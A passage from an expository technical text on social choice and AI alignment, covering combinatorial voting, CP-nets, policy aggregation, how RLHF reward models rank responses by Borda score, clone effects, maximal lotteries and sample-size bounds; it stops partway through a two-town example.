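In *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, Lang introduced the term "combinatorial vote" for group decisions about connected issues and studied the complexity of finding the best decision. In *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues survey languages for describing preferences over such issues.

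One such language uses weighted logical formulas. A voter might give 5 points to "30 or 38" and 4 points to "not 30, or not 38". The value of a combination is the total weight of the formulas it satisfies, so passing exactly one of the two propositions earns all 9 points.

Longer lists can contain conflicts. For example, every combination of decisions on A and B satisfies exactly three of the four formulas "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". Finding the combination that satisfies the most two-issue formulas like these is called MAX-2SAT. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved it NP-hard in 1976, a result that Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use in *Policy Aggregation*. Finding the best combination can therefore be NP-hard even for a single voter who gives every formula the same weight. With 100 issues, there are only 19,800 different formulas that link two issues,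 so the ballot fits into a small file, but there are 2^100 combinations to choose from.

If the aim is the highest total number of points, the difficulty lies in finding the best combination rather than in adding up the voters' weights, and more voters hardly add to the work. A program totals the weights that all the voters give to each formula, which produces a single list like one voter's. With 30 issues, at most 1,740 formulas link two issues. Checking all of them for about a billion combinations takes about 1.9 trillion steps, or half an hour at a billion steps a second, whether the totals come from three people or eight billion. With 60 issues, the same search would take about 260,000 years.

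Combining the wishes of many voters can also create the difficulty. A hard list of formulas could come from thousands of voters who each contribute one. Each voter could name a favourite combination immediately, and the problem would become hard only when a program tried to satisfy as many of them as possible. Conflict between wishes makes the list hard, and it can arise within one person or between many.

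Adding up points also assumes that a point means the same to every voter. Majority comparisons avoid this assumption, but they can make the second voter matter more.

### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes a voter's preferences without assigning points. An arrow runs from each issue to the issues whose preferred answers depend on it, and each issue has a table of preferences. In an example from Lukasiewicz and Malizia, a diner prefers meat to fish, red wine with meat, and white wine with fish. The table for wine has two rows, one for each main dish.

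An issue that depends on k other yes-or-no issues needs 2^k rows. If each of 30 issues depends on at most three others, the whole network has at most 240 rows. An issue that depended on all 29 others would need about 537 million rows.

If the arrows do not form a cycle, a program can find one voter's favourite combination in linear time. It goes through the issues in the order of the arrows and chooses the preferred answer each time, here meat and then red wine.

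Comparing two combinations is harder. The voter prefers one combination to another if a series of single changes, each an improvement, leads from the second to the first. The series may change something and later change it back. For example, the diner can improve on fish with red wine by switching to white wine, then to meat, then back to red. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove that deciding whether such a series exists is NP-hard, even if the dependencies among issues have no cycles and each issue depends on at most three others.

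The proof represents each variable in a logical formula by two switches, both of which must end up on. If the "true" switch goes on first, the parts of the formula that need the variable to be true can change until the other switch goes on too. The order in which the two switches go on therefore encodes a choice of true or false for each variable. The path can reach its target only if those choices satisfy the formula.

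Lukasiewicz and Malizia consider two standards for groups. A combination is Pareto optimal if no other combination is better for every voter, and majority optimal if no other combination is better for more than half of the voters. The table covers cycle-free networks in which the number of paths between issues stays polynomial.

| Problem | One voter | Several voters |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Pareto-optimal combination | Linear time | Linear time, because any voter's favourite will do |
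| Compare two combinations | NP-complete | NP-complete for both standards |
| Check whether a given combination is Pareto optimal | Easy | coNP-complete, even with two voters |
| Decide whether a majority-optimal combination exists | Always yes | Complete for Σ₂P, a class above NP |

The third row is evidence that optimization is not the only source of difficulty. With one voter, a program only has to check whether changing any single answer would be an improvement. With two, an alternative that both prefer may be many changes away, and Lukasiewicz and Malizia call the second voter "an essential source of complexity". With any number of voters, the problem stays in coNP, the class in which a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, so voters after the second do not move it to a harder class.

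The last row shows how much harder the problem becomes when the alternatives can't be listed. A program with a list could find the answer in the margin table, but with CP-nets it has to decide whether there is a combination that no other combination beats. Even checking a proposed answer is coNP-complete.

### An infinite set with a convenient shape

A triangle contains infinitely many points, but if a voter's satisfaction rises steadily in one direction, at least one corner is always a best point, so checking the three corners is enough. Alamdari and colleagues use the same idea to choose a policy for an AI system that serves several people.

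In this model, the system moves between a finite number of states. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. People agree about how this environment works, but each person has their own rewards for the actions in each state.

Their test case has five warehouses, each of which is normal, at risk or having an incident. At each step, the system can monitor one warehouse or none. This gives 3^5 = 243 states and six actions, so there are 6^243, or about 10^189, policies that always take the same action in the same state. If policies can also choose at random, there are infinitely many.

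A policy can instead be described by the share of time the system spends on each state-action pair, which takes 243 × 6 = 1,458 numbers. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of these shares. Linear programming can therefore find one person's best policy, or the policy with the highest total reward, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

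Doubling one person's rewards doubles that person's influence on the total, but people's behaviour does not reveal the scale of their rewards. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use rankings. Their version of the Borda rule scores an alternative by how much of the polytope's volume a person ranks below it, rather than by how many alternatives the person ranks below it. Randomised algorithms can estimate this volume in polynomial time.

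These volume estimates make two fairness rules easy to compute. Under the "proportional veto core", 20 per cent of the people can together veto 20 per cent of the policies. To find a policy that survives every such veto, the algorithm lets each of the n people in turn cut off the part they like least. Each cut removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies always remain.

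"Quantile fairness" looks for a policy that each person prefers to at least a given share of all policies, and makes that share as large as possible. The share can always be at least 1/e, about 37 per cent, however many people there are, because any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at the centre of gravity does not depend on people's preferences, so the algorithm searches for a higher share by repeatedly halving the range of possible shares. At each step it solves a linear program with one constraint per person.

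The guarantee cannot be much higher in general. Suppose a single state has three actions, and each of three people objects to a different one. Any policy takes some action at least a third of the time, and the person who objects to that action prefers the policy to at most 4/9 of all policies.

In tests with five people who each cared about a different warehouse, maximising the total reward almost ignored one person. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for that method and about 0.02 for both the Borda and quantile rules. Every rule took less than ten minutes for 243 states and ten people, though estimating the volumes from 500,000 random policies took up to two more hours.

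Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms. A language model far exceeds that scale. If every unfinished text counts as a state, texts of up to 100 tokens give about as many states as there are texts, too many for anyone to write down the polytope. The polytope's shape makes the search easy only when the list of states is short.

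### Policy problems that remain hard

Plurality is one of the easiest voting rules to compute from a list of alternatives. When the alternatives are policies, the plurality winner is the policy that is optimal for the most people, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a network of points joined by links. Each point becomes a person, and each link becomes a state with two actions, one for each person it joins. A policy is ideal for a person only if it always takes that person's action at all of their links, so it cannot be ideal for two people who share a link. The plurality winner's supporters therefore form the largest possible group of points with no links between them, which is NP-hard to find. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a policy with much more than 1/√n of the winner's support, where n is the number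 of people.

Approval voting is easy or hard to compute depending on how demanding people are. Suppose people approve of a policy if they prefer it to at least a given share of all policies. Up to a share of 1/e, there is always a policy that everyone approves of, and linear programming finds it. Above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, by a reduction from MAX-2SAT. These results do not settle the cases in between.

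The complexity of the Borda rule over policies is also open, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is NP-hard. A quantile-fair policy is guaranteed at least 37 per cent of the highest possible Borda score, apart from a small error in the search.

The number of voters matters a great deal in the plurality problem. Linear programming can quickly find each person's ideal policy, so the hard part is deciding whom to satisfy. With ten people, a program can use linear programming to check, for each of the 1,024 groups, whether some policy is ideal for everyone in the group. With 100 people, there are 2^100 groups, which is too many to check. But if the numbers of states and actions are fixed, the number of regions to check grows only polynomially with the number of people. Plurality over policies is therefore like the Young rule, which becomes hard only when the numbers of voters and alternatives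 both grow. Premise 4 does not hold in general for plurality over policies, because combining the preferences of a large population can be hard even when each person's own problem is easy.

### The impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues apply a similar geometric idea to the infinitely many possible settings of an AI model's parameters. They assume that a fixed list of features describes every option and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The model repeatedly chooses between two options, and its designers know how often each choice will come up.

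The "impact" of a model is how much its choices increase or decrease each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of the model's impacts on the features, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex polytope, with at most one dimension per feature. Linear programming can find the best impact in this polytope, and a program can then convert it into model parameters, at least to any desired accuracy.

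Suppose that half of the choices are between a more and a less detailed reply, and the other half between a more and a less cautious one. The two replies always differ by 2 units. The impact on each feature can then be anything from −½ to ½, so the possible impacts form a square. Ann gives detail a weight of 4 and does not care about caution. Ben gives detail a weight of −1 and caution a weight of ½. The average weight on each feature is positive, so always choosing the more detailed and the more cautious reply maximises total welfare. Ann's welfare is then 4 × ½ = 2, and Ben's is −½ + ¼ = −¼, which is worse for him than if the model chose at random.

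A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for each person, which adds one linear constraint per person. With a minimum of 0, the best model still always chooses the more cautious reply but chooses the more detailed one only three-quarters of the time. Ann's welfare drops to 1 and Ben's rises to 0, so protecting Ben reduces total welfare from 1¾ to 1.

Without such constraints, the number of people has almost no effect on the optimization. A program averages everyone's weights once and then uses the average to make each choice. With 15 features, even eight billion people's preferences reduce to 15 numbers.

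Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on people's choices in four areas: kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. For the last, they used data from 2,387 people and 15 features derived from the text of the responses. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of estimated welfare reduced the average, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate.

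They also checked whether utilities are linear by adding the square of each feature. This improved predictions on both of their measures only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent. If the quadratic utilities were correct, using the linear ones would reduce welfare by about 1 per cent for kidney allocation and by at most 4 per cent in the other areas.

This is reassuring about the shape of the utilities but not about the choice of features, because squaring the listed features cannot reveal a missing one. For language model responses, the linear model correctly predicted 74.5 per cent of the choices not used to fit it. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 features are enough in practice, and the guaranteed minimum protects people only to the extent that the features capture what they care about.

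## How training on human comparisons aggregates preferences over unlisted responses

A program can search a polytope or a set of yes-or-no issues only if somebody has described the alternatives in that form. Developers who train language models usually skip this step and fit a reward model to people's comparisons of sample responses. Because those people disagree, fitting the reward model combines their conflicting preferences, so it acts as a voting rule.

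### An early case: the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when every option kills someone. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and six co-authors used the answers of 1.3 million people to build what they called a voting-based system for ethical decision making. The dilemmas vary in who is in the car, who is on the road and who is breaking the law, so there are far too many for anyone to vote on each in advance.

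The system describes each outcome by a set of features and learns how much weight each person gives to each feature. It then averages everyone's weights and, for each new dilemma, picks the outcome that scores highest with the average weights. As in the impact space, only the averaging depends on the number of people. Under the statistical model of choice that Noothigattu and co-authors assumed, several standard voting rules, including the Borda and Copeland rules, would pick the same outcome as the system.

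Later work also learned preferences first and aggregated them afterwards. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) mentions WeBuildAI, a 2019 system that inferred people's full rankings from a few answers and then applied a voting rule to those rankings. Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia later studied which fairness conditions such learned scores satisfy. RLHF, the method developers use for chatbots, is cruder in that it normally pools everyone's answers and fits one set of scores to them, without a separate model of each person.

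### From comparisons to a trained model

A typical RLHF pipeline has four steps:

1. Take a language model that can already answer questions, and sample two responses to the same prompt.
2. Ask an annotator which response is better. Repeat this for many prompts and many annotators.
3. Fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers.
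4. Adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x) is the reward of response x, the model predicts that a random annotator prefers x to y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded answers most likely, which means minimising the loss

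L = − Σ log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The fitting would be ordinary statistics if there were one true set of rewards and annotators' answers were noisy measurements of it. When annotators want different things, no true set exists, and the result depends on how the loss trades one person's answers off against another's.

### Why the reward model ranks by Borda score

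Suppose that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that there are plenty of answers, and that each response can have any reward. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. If r(x) rises slightly, the loss from comparing x with y changes in proportion to σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences must cancel out, so for every response x

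Σ P(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

with both sums over all the responses y. The left side is the Borda score of x, divided by the number of voters. (Comparing x with itself adds ½ to both sides.) The right side depends on x only through r(x), and it rises whenever r(x) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

An example from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows the calculation. It has three groups of annotators: 40 per cent mostly rank the responses abc, 30 per cent mostly rank them cab, and 30 per cent mostly rank them bca. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each row's response to each column's, along with the fitted rewards. Only the differences between rewards matter, so b's reward can be set to 0.

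| | Over a | Over b | Over c | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| b | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | 0.91 | −0.12 |

With these rewards, the model predicts that a wins 53 per cent of comparisons with b and 56 per cent of those with c. These sum to 1.09, as the condition requires, but the individual predictions are wrong, since only 45 per cent of annotators prefer a to c. The majorities form a cycle, which a single scale of rewards cannot represent.

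According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had the equation in 1929, in work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They added a small penalty on large rewards, because without it a response that wins every comparison would have no finite best reward.

Some developers collect several answers to each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same loss then ranks responses by the Copeland rule instead. In the example, each of the three responses wins one majority contest, so all three would get the same reward.

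The last step of the pipeline can magnify small differences in reward. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for change, the new probability of each response is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × reward),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model gives a, b and c a third each. With β = 1, the probabilities become 37, 33 and 29 per cent. With β = 20, they become 91, 8 and 1 per cent, although a leads b by only 9 points in a total of about 100.

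### Why this needs no list

Nobody can rank 10^470 possible responses on a Borda ballot. But a response's Borda score is an average, the probability that a random person prefers it to a random rival, so it can be estimated by sampling, as in an opinion poll. After 1,000 comparisons with random rivals, each judged by a random person, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true value. This accuracy does not depend on the size of the population or the number of possible rivals.

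The Kemeny rule has no comparable shortcut. We can estimate the majority margin between any two responses from a sample, but the best place for a response in a Kemeny ranking depends on where all the others go.

If each response needed its own comparisons, even 1,000 per response would be far too many. The reward model avoids this by learning from all the comparisons at once. It is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, so what it learns from one text affects how it scores similar texts. Each training step reads two responses, computes their rewards and adjusts the parameters. The total work is roughly proportional to the product of the number of comparisons, the number of parameters and the length of the texts. The values of n and m affect this work only indirectly, because a more varied population or a wider range of responses may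 require more comparisons and a larger model.

Scoring a response is also much easier than finding the best one. The formula for the new probabilities requires a sum over every possible response, which no computer can compute. Reinforcement learning approximates the result by sampling responses from the current model, scoring them and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. It may never sample the response with the highest reward.

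### What a Borda winner is like

The Borda rule favours responses that do fairly well against most rivals, and it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Suppose 80 per cent of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The other 20 per cent need that information badly. The answer without it wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

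Researchers tested the theory on an infinite set of alternatives, the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values each number below 0.8 at the number itself. For each number from 0.8 up, half the people value it at twice the number and the other half at zero, so its average value is still the number itself. The average value of 0.9 is therefore higher than that of 0.79, but its Borda score is only 0.5, compared with about 0.89 for 0.79, because half the people rank 0.9 at the bottom. The number 0.4 also has a Borda score of 0.5. The rewards a trained model learned closely matched the Borda scores.

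Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real data from Anthropic, in which some annotators judged which of two responses was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. In effect, the data had two kinds of voters. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, they checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness data did so for 52 per cent of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness data for 4 per cent, and one trained on both for 25 per cent. However, the harmlessness model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

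The combined model did better when it estimated a range of rewards for each response and scored the response by the low end of that range. One version of this method scored the harmful answer higher for only 13 per cent of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the ordinary combined model. A response that one group likes and the other strongly rejects has a wide range, so the method changes the voting rule to give more weight to objections. It needed no additional annotators and no list of responses.

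### The sampled responses affect the result

A Borda score is an average over rivals, so it depends on which rivals the developer samples. In the three-response example, the developer can make any of the responses win by changing the mix of rivals, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. Because b does well against c and a does badly, b overtakes a if c makes up more than about 42 per cent of the rivals. If 60 per cent of the rivals are a, 10 per cent are b and 30 per cent are c, c comes first with a score of 0.52, ahead of a with 0.50 and b with 0.46.

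Procaccia and colleagues add an exact copy of c to the example. The totals become 1.54 for a, 1.64 for b and 1.41 for each copy of c, so b now gets the highest reward. This can easily happen by accident, because the responses that annotators compare usually come from a language model, which may give the same answer many times in slightly different words. How often it does so reflects how the model generates text rather than what people want.

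A program can merge exact copies before training, but responses that differ by a synonym are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues therefore represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. They weight each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled response, then multiply each term of the loss by the weights of the two responses in it.

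For example, if the space is a unit square with sampled responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its near-duplicate get 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, which is not much more than the third response had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if people's preferences change gradually across the space, a duplicate's effect on the rewards approaches zero as it gets closer to the original.

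Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, romance-focused descriptions got the highest average reward at first, but adding near-duplicates to the data moved art-focused descriptions into first place. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The test shows that the problem can occur with real text, but not how common it is. The researchers doubt that descriptions of Paris would normally divide so sharply by topic.

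The repair replaces the arbitrary influence of how many copies are in the sample with that of how large each response's region is, which is also arbitrary but at least visible. If c's region covered half the space, b would win under the weighted loss too, however few copies of c were in the sample. Somebody has to decide which texts count as similar and what the whole space is, and neither follows from annotators' preferences.

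### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers x to y, then x has the higher Borda score, since anyone who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it. A reward model that could give every response its own reward would therefore respect unanimous preferences. Real reward models have a limited number of parameters shared across all responses, so they can give y a higher reward than x even when everyone prefers x.

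Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example with three responses and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the responses from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight ranks them from lowest to highest. The model cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings, including both that put the middle response first.

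Training can also overrule a unanimous preference that the model is able to respect. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with only one annotator. Suppose the two features are detail and courtesy, and the annotator gives detail a weight of 0.1 and courtesy a weight of 1. Response a has 1 for detail and 0 for courtesy, response b has 0 for both, and response c has −0.01 for detail and 0.01 for courtesy. The annotator therefore values a at 0.1, c at 0.009 and b at 0, and ranks them in that order.

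Suppose that the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1. Weights in the annotator's proportions get all three comparisons right, but only by small margins, and the loss is 1.98. If all the weight is on detail, response a leads b and c by about 1, and the loss falls to 1.32. These weights also put c just below b, although the annotator prefers c, but the loss is barely higher for a narrow error than for a narrow correct ranking. The weights that minimize the loss are very close to these. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, which training allocates to the comparisons where it reduces the loss most.

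Real training need not limit the weights this way, but disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. Larger weights make the model more confident, which increases the loss for every annotator who disagrees with it. Ge and colleagues use this effect to prove their theorem. In their proof, two groups rank three responses in opposite orders, and each response has a near-duplicate. Both groups prefer the duplicate of the third response to the original, but the fitted model ranks the original higher. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar ones. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but correcting it does not affect the result.

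Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference if its output has to be linear, so using majorities instead of individual answers does not help. To fix this, they propose a version of the Copeland rule with unanimity added as a constraint. It fills the collective ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference.

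The method checks each possibility with a linear program, so it takes polynomial time, but it needs a list of the responses. For 1,000 sampled responses, it may have to solve about half a million linear programs, and it requires the majority's choice on every pair. It also assumes that a linear model could reproduce each annotator's ranking.

With a fixed number of features, the number of rankings a linear model can produce grows only polynomially with m, instead of as m!, so a program could in principle find the best Kemeny ranking among them by trying them all. This is practical only with very few features, because the exponent increases with their number. Ge and colleagues also show that the Kemeny rule, when restricted to such rankings, can overrule a unanimous preference, which the ordinary Kemeny rule never does.

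### Larger models, better data and exceptions

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model does not solve this problem if the model's size is fixed. Their counterexamples cover polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The counterexamples need only three voters, two of whom agree completely, but the number of responses grows, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A larger model can handle any one of these examples, but it fails on another with more responses. Hollender and Kraiczy suspect, but have not proved, that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

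Some developers train models on a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. A reward model that violates unanimity could then prefer a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another. Unanimity may seem a weak requirement when the voters are annotators, because a large group of them hardly ever agrees completely.

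Changing the data works better than enlarging the model, at least in theory. Each comparison of two responses has a direction, which is how their features differ, and a length, which is how much they differ. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, even between responses outside the data, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length. In the example with detail and courtesy, two of the three comparisons were long and pointed almost entirely towards detail, and the third was short.

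Both conditions are needed for the proof. A counterexample, whose proof Hollender and Kraiczy completed with the help of GPT-6, shows that evenly spread directions alone are not enough. Equalising the lengths is easy, because a program can rescale each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions is much harder when each response has thousands of features. Even with ideal data, the model's ranking may differ from a majority ranking that it could have reproduced.

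Nasipuri and colleagues (October 2026) instead allow exceptions by adding a separate correction to the reward of each sampled response. They use a linear program to minimize the total size of the corrections while requiring the rewards to respect unanimous and majority preferences. For example, if three responses have feature values of 0, 1 and 2 and the weight is 1, a correction of 1.001 to the middle response gives rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, which ranks the middle response first.

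When majorities form a cycle, the program first has to drop some of them. Choosing which to drop is the feedback arc set problem, which also makes the Kemeny rule hard. A fast approximation is enough here because the method does not need to drop the fewest majorities possible. The method never drops a unanimous preference, and it always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

These guarantees apply only to the responses on the list. A new response has no correction, so its score comes from the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore offer a second program that also penalises mistakes in the linear part, though this makes the corrections larger. On a data set of real annotators' preferences, the resulting linear model violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 per cent less often than one fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, but it still violated some.

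### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

Every method so far gives each response a score, and a ranking by score cannot match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing a probability for each response. A lottery suits a language model better than a presidential election because the model already picks its responses at random.

Let M(x, y) be the majority margin of x over y as a share of the voters. In the three-response example, M(a, b) = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, M(b, c) = 0.28 and M(c, a) = 0.10. A lottery with probabilities p is maximal if, for every response z,

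Σ p(x) × M(x, z) ≥ 0.

When a response drawn from the lottery is compared with z, on average at least as many people prefer the lottery's response as prefer z. If no single response beats the lottery, no mixture of responses can beat it either.

In a cycle of three, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the ratio is 0.28 : 0.10 : 0.28, so a gets about 42 per cent, b 15 per cent and c 42 per cent. Against a, for instance, the lottery loses 0.15 × 0.28 when it draws b and gains 0.42 × 0.10 when it draws c, which cancel out. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

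A maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming finds one in polynomial time. For 1,000 responses, the linear program has 1,000 probabilities and 1,000 inequalities, while the integer program for a Kemeny ranking has hundreds of millions of constraints. Both programs need only the table of margins, but the Kemeny rule has to put all the responses in order.

Copies also affect lotteries less. If the sample contains c twice, the two copies share c's 42 per cent, and the probabilities of a and b don't change. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are. Suppose c is the only response, and someone adds a new version with one better word. If 51 per cent of people prefer the new version, it is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

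### Self-play when there is no list

The linear program needs a probability for every response, so solving it for 10^470 responses is infeasible. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced, uses training to look for the same kind of lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Two language models then play a game in which both answer the same prompt and each is trained to give the response people would prefer. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

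A response's average result against the opponent in this game is its score under the Borda rule, with the opponent's responses as the rivals. Ordinary RLHF draws the rivals from a fixed sample, so the choice of sample can decide the winner. In self-play, the rivals change as the models learn. If the opponent answers with a, b and c in the proportions of the maximal lottery, each of the three responses scores one half, and no other strategy scores higher.

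The best reply to a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so a model that always switched to the best reply would cycle through them for ever. Self-play methods instead change the model gradually and train it against opponents built from its own earlier versions. As in RLHF, they also penalise each player for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

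Moving from a list to self-play gives up the exact solution and the means of checking it. With 1,000 listed responses, a linear program finds a maximal lottery, and 1,000 sums confirm that nothing on the list beats it. A language model in training is compared only with the opponents that training produces, so some other text might still beat it. The theorems apply to the equilibrium, which self-play only approaches, using a network that may be unable to represent it and a preference model that may mispredict what people want. The penalty for departing from the original model also changes the equilibrium, making it depend on which responses that model already favoured. Halpern and colleagues report that the equilibrium keeps its welfare guarantee, but only in comparison with models that stay as close to the original as it does.

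## How many people must be asked, and how much each must answer

Reward models, maximal lotteries and Kemeny rankings all start from the share of people who prefer one alternative to another. Somebody has to collect those shares first, which can take more work than the computation. A computer could add up eight billion Borda ballots in minutes, but no organisation has ever collected that many.

### A sample in place of the population

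Suppose a researcher picks k voters at random and asks each to rank all m alternatives. For any pair of alternatives a and b, the share of the sample that prefers a to b is an estimate of the share in the population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2kε²).

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. (Statisticians call this a union bound.) The sum is m(m − 1) × e^(−2kε²). Setting it equal to an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and solving for k gives

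k = ln(m(m − 1)/δ) / (2ε²).

The size of the population does not appear in this formula. With 20 alternatives, an error of at most two percentage points and a 1 per cent chance of failure, k is ln(38,000)/0.0008, or about 13,200 voters, whether the population is a city of a million people or the whole world. A million alternatives would take about 40,300 voters. The 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens would take about 2.7 million, although no voter could rank that many replies.

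Greater precision increases the required sample much more than extra alternatives do. Halving the permitted error quadruples the sample, so an error of 0.1 points with 20 alternatives would take about 5.3 million voters. No sample can reliably identify the winner of a national election decided by a few hundred votes.

Estimating each pairwise share to within two percentage points is enough for an approximate answer under rules that use only those shares. Each Borda score, expressed as a share of comparisons won, is off by at most two points. In the full population, a maximal lottery computed from the sample wins at least 48 per cent of comparisons against any alternative. With 20 alternatives, a Kemeny ranking computed from the sample has at most 7.6 more disagreements per voter, out of a possible 190, than the best ranking.

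All of this depends on choosing the voters at random. If a developer recruits only English-speaking contractors, recruiting more of them gives a more precise estimate of what English-speaking contractors want, but not of what the wider population wants.

### The length of the ballot

The formula assumes that every sampled voter ranks all the alternatives. Each answer to a question of the form "a or b?" can at best halve the number of rankings a voter might have in mind. Twenty alternatives have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, so a full ranking takes at least 62 comparisons, or about five minutes at five seconds each. Ranking 1,000 alternatives takes at least 8,530 comparisons, or almost twelve hours. Ranking a million would take about 18.5 million comparisons, or nearly three years of answering without a break.

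*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) cites experiments in which even an increase from three candidates to six led voters to put less effort into learning about them and to rely on arbitrary shortcuts.

A researcher can instead ask each person to compare only one pair of alternatives. Each pair then needs its own sample, so the researcher must ask far more people. The table uses the same two-point error and 1 per cent chance of failure.

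| Alternatives | People, if each ranks everything | Comparisons per person, at least | People, if each makes one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13,200 | 62 | 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 8,530 | 11.5 billion |
| 1 million | 40,300 | 18.5 million | 2 × 10^16 |

If each person made only one comparison, the researcher would run out of people, because 1,000 alternatives form 499,500 pairs. Full rankings avoid this shortage because a voter who prefers a to b and b to c does not also have to compare a with c.

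The Borda rule needs far fewer answers because it uses only each alternative's average result. With 1,000 alternatives, comparing each one with random rivals about 15,300 times is enough to estimate all the Borda scores to within two points. That takes about 15 million comparisons instead of 11.5 billion, which helps explain why training a reward model is practical.

### Ballots that show only a few alternatives

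Some rules cannot work from partial ballots, however many people fill them in. Consider two towns with eight voters each.

| | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 4 voters: abc | 3 voters: cba | 1 voter: bac |
| Town 2 | 4 voters: bac | 3 voters: cab | 1 voter: abc |

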